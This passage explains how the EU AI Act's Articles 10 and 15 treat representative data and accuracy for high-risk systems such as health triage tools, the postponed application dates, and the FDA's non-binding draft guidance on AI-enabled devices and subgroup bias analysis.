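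The current wording of the European Commission's *Article 10* requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. Where applicable, this includes the groups of people on whom developers intend the system to be used. Developers must also consider the geographical, behavioural and other features of the setting, examine the data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and take measures against them. A developer who tests a triage system for Zulu speakers only in English would struggle to meet these requirements.

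The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently throughout its life. The system's instructions must state its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, and these could include passing cases to a person. But it sets no minimum score and does not itself require a separate figure for each group, so an average could hide poor performance on one group.

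Most of these duties do not yet apply. The amending regulation of July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The European Union attributed the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The permission in Article 4a already applies, so developers can use it to test for bias before the duties begin.

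### The position of the US medical regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, this covers only some AI health tools, depending largely on whether the software is intended for a medical purpose. A general chatbot that people ask about their symptoms may therefore fall outside the rules.

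The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends what developers should submit for approval of AI tools that count as devices. The draft refers to studies with subgroup analysis as a check for bias, according to the law firm Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. The agency has also asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of these devices in use.

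The document is marked as non-binding and "not for implementation", so its recommendation on subgroups is not a legal requirement. The FDA has put the final version on its B-list of guidance that it plans to publish if resources permit. The security company Blue Goat Cyber still described the document as a draft on 22 October 2026.
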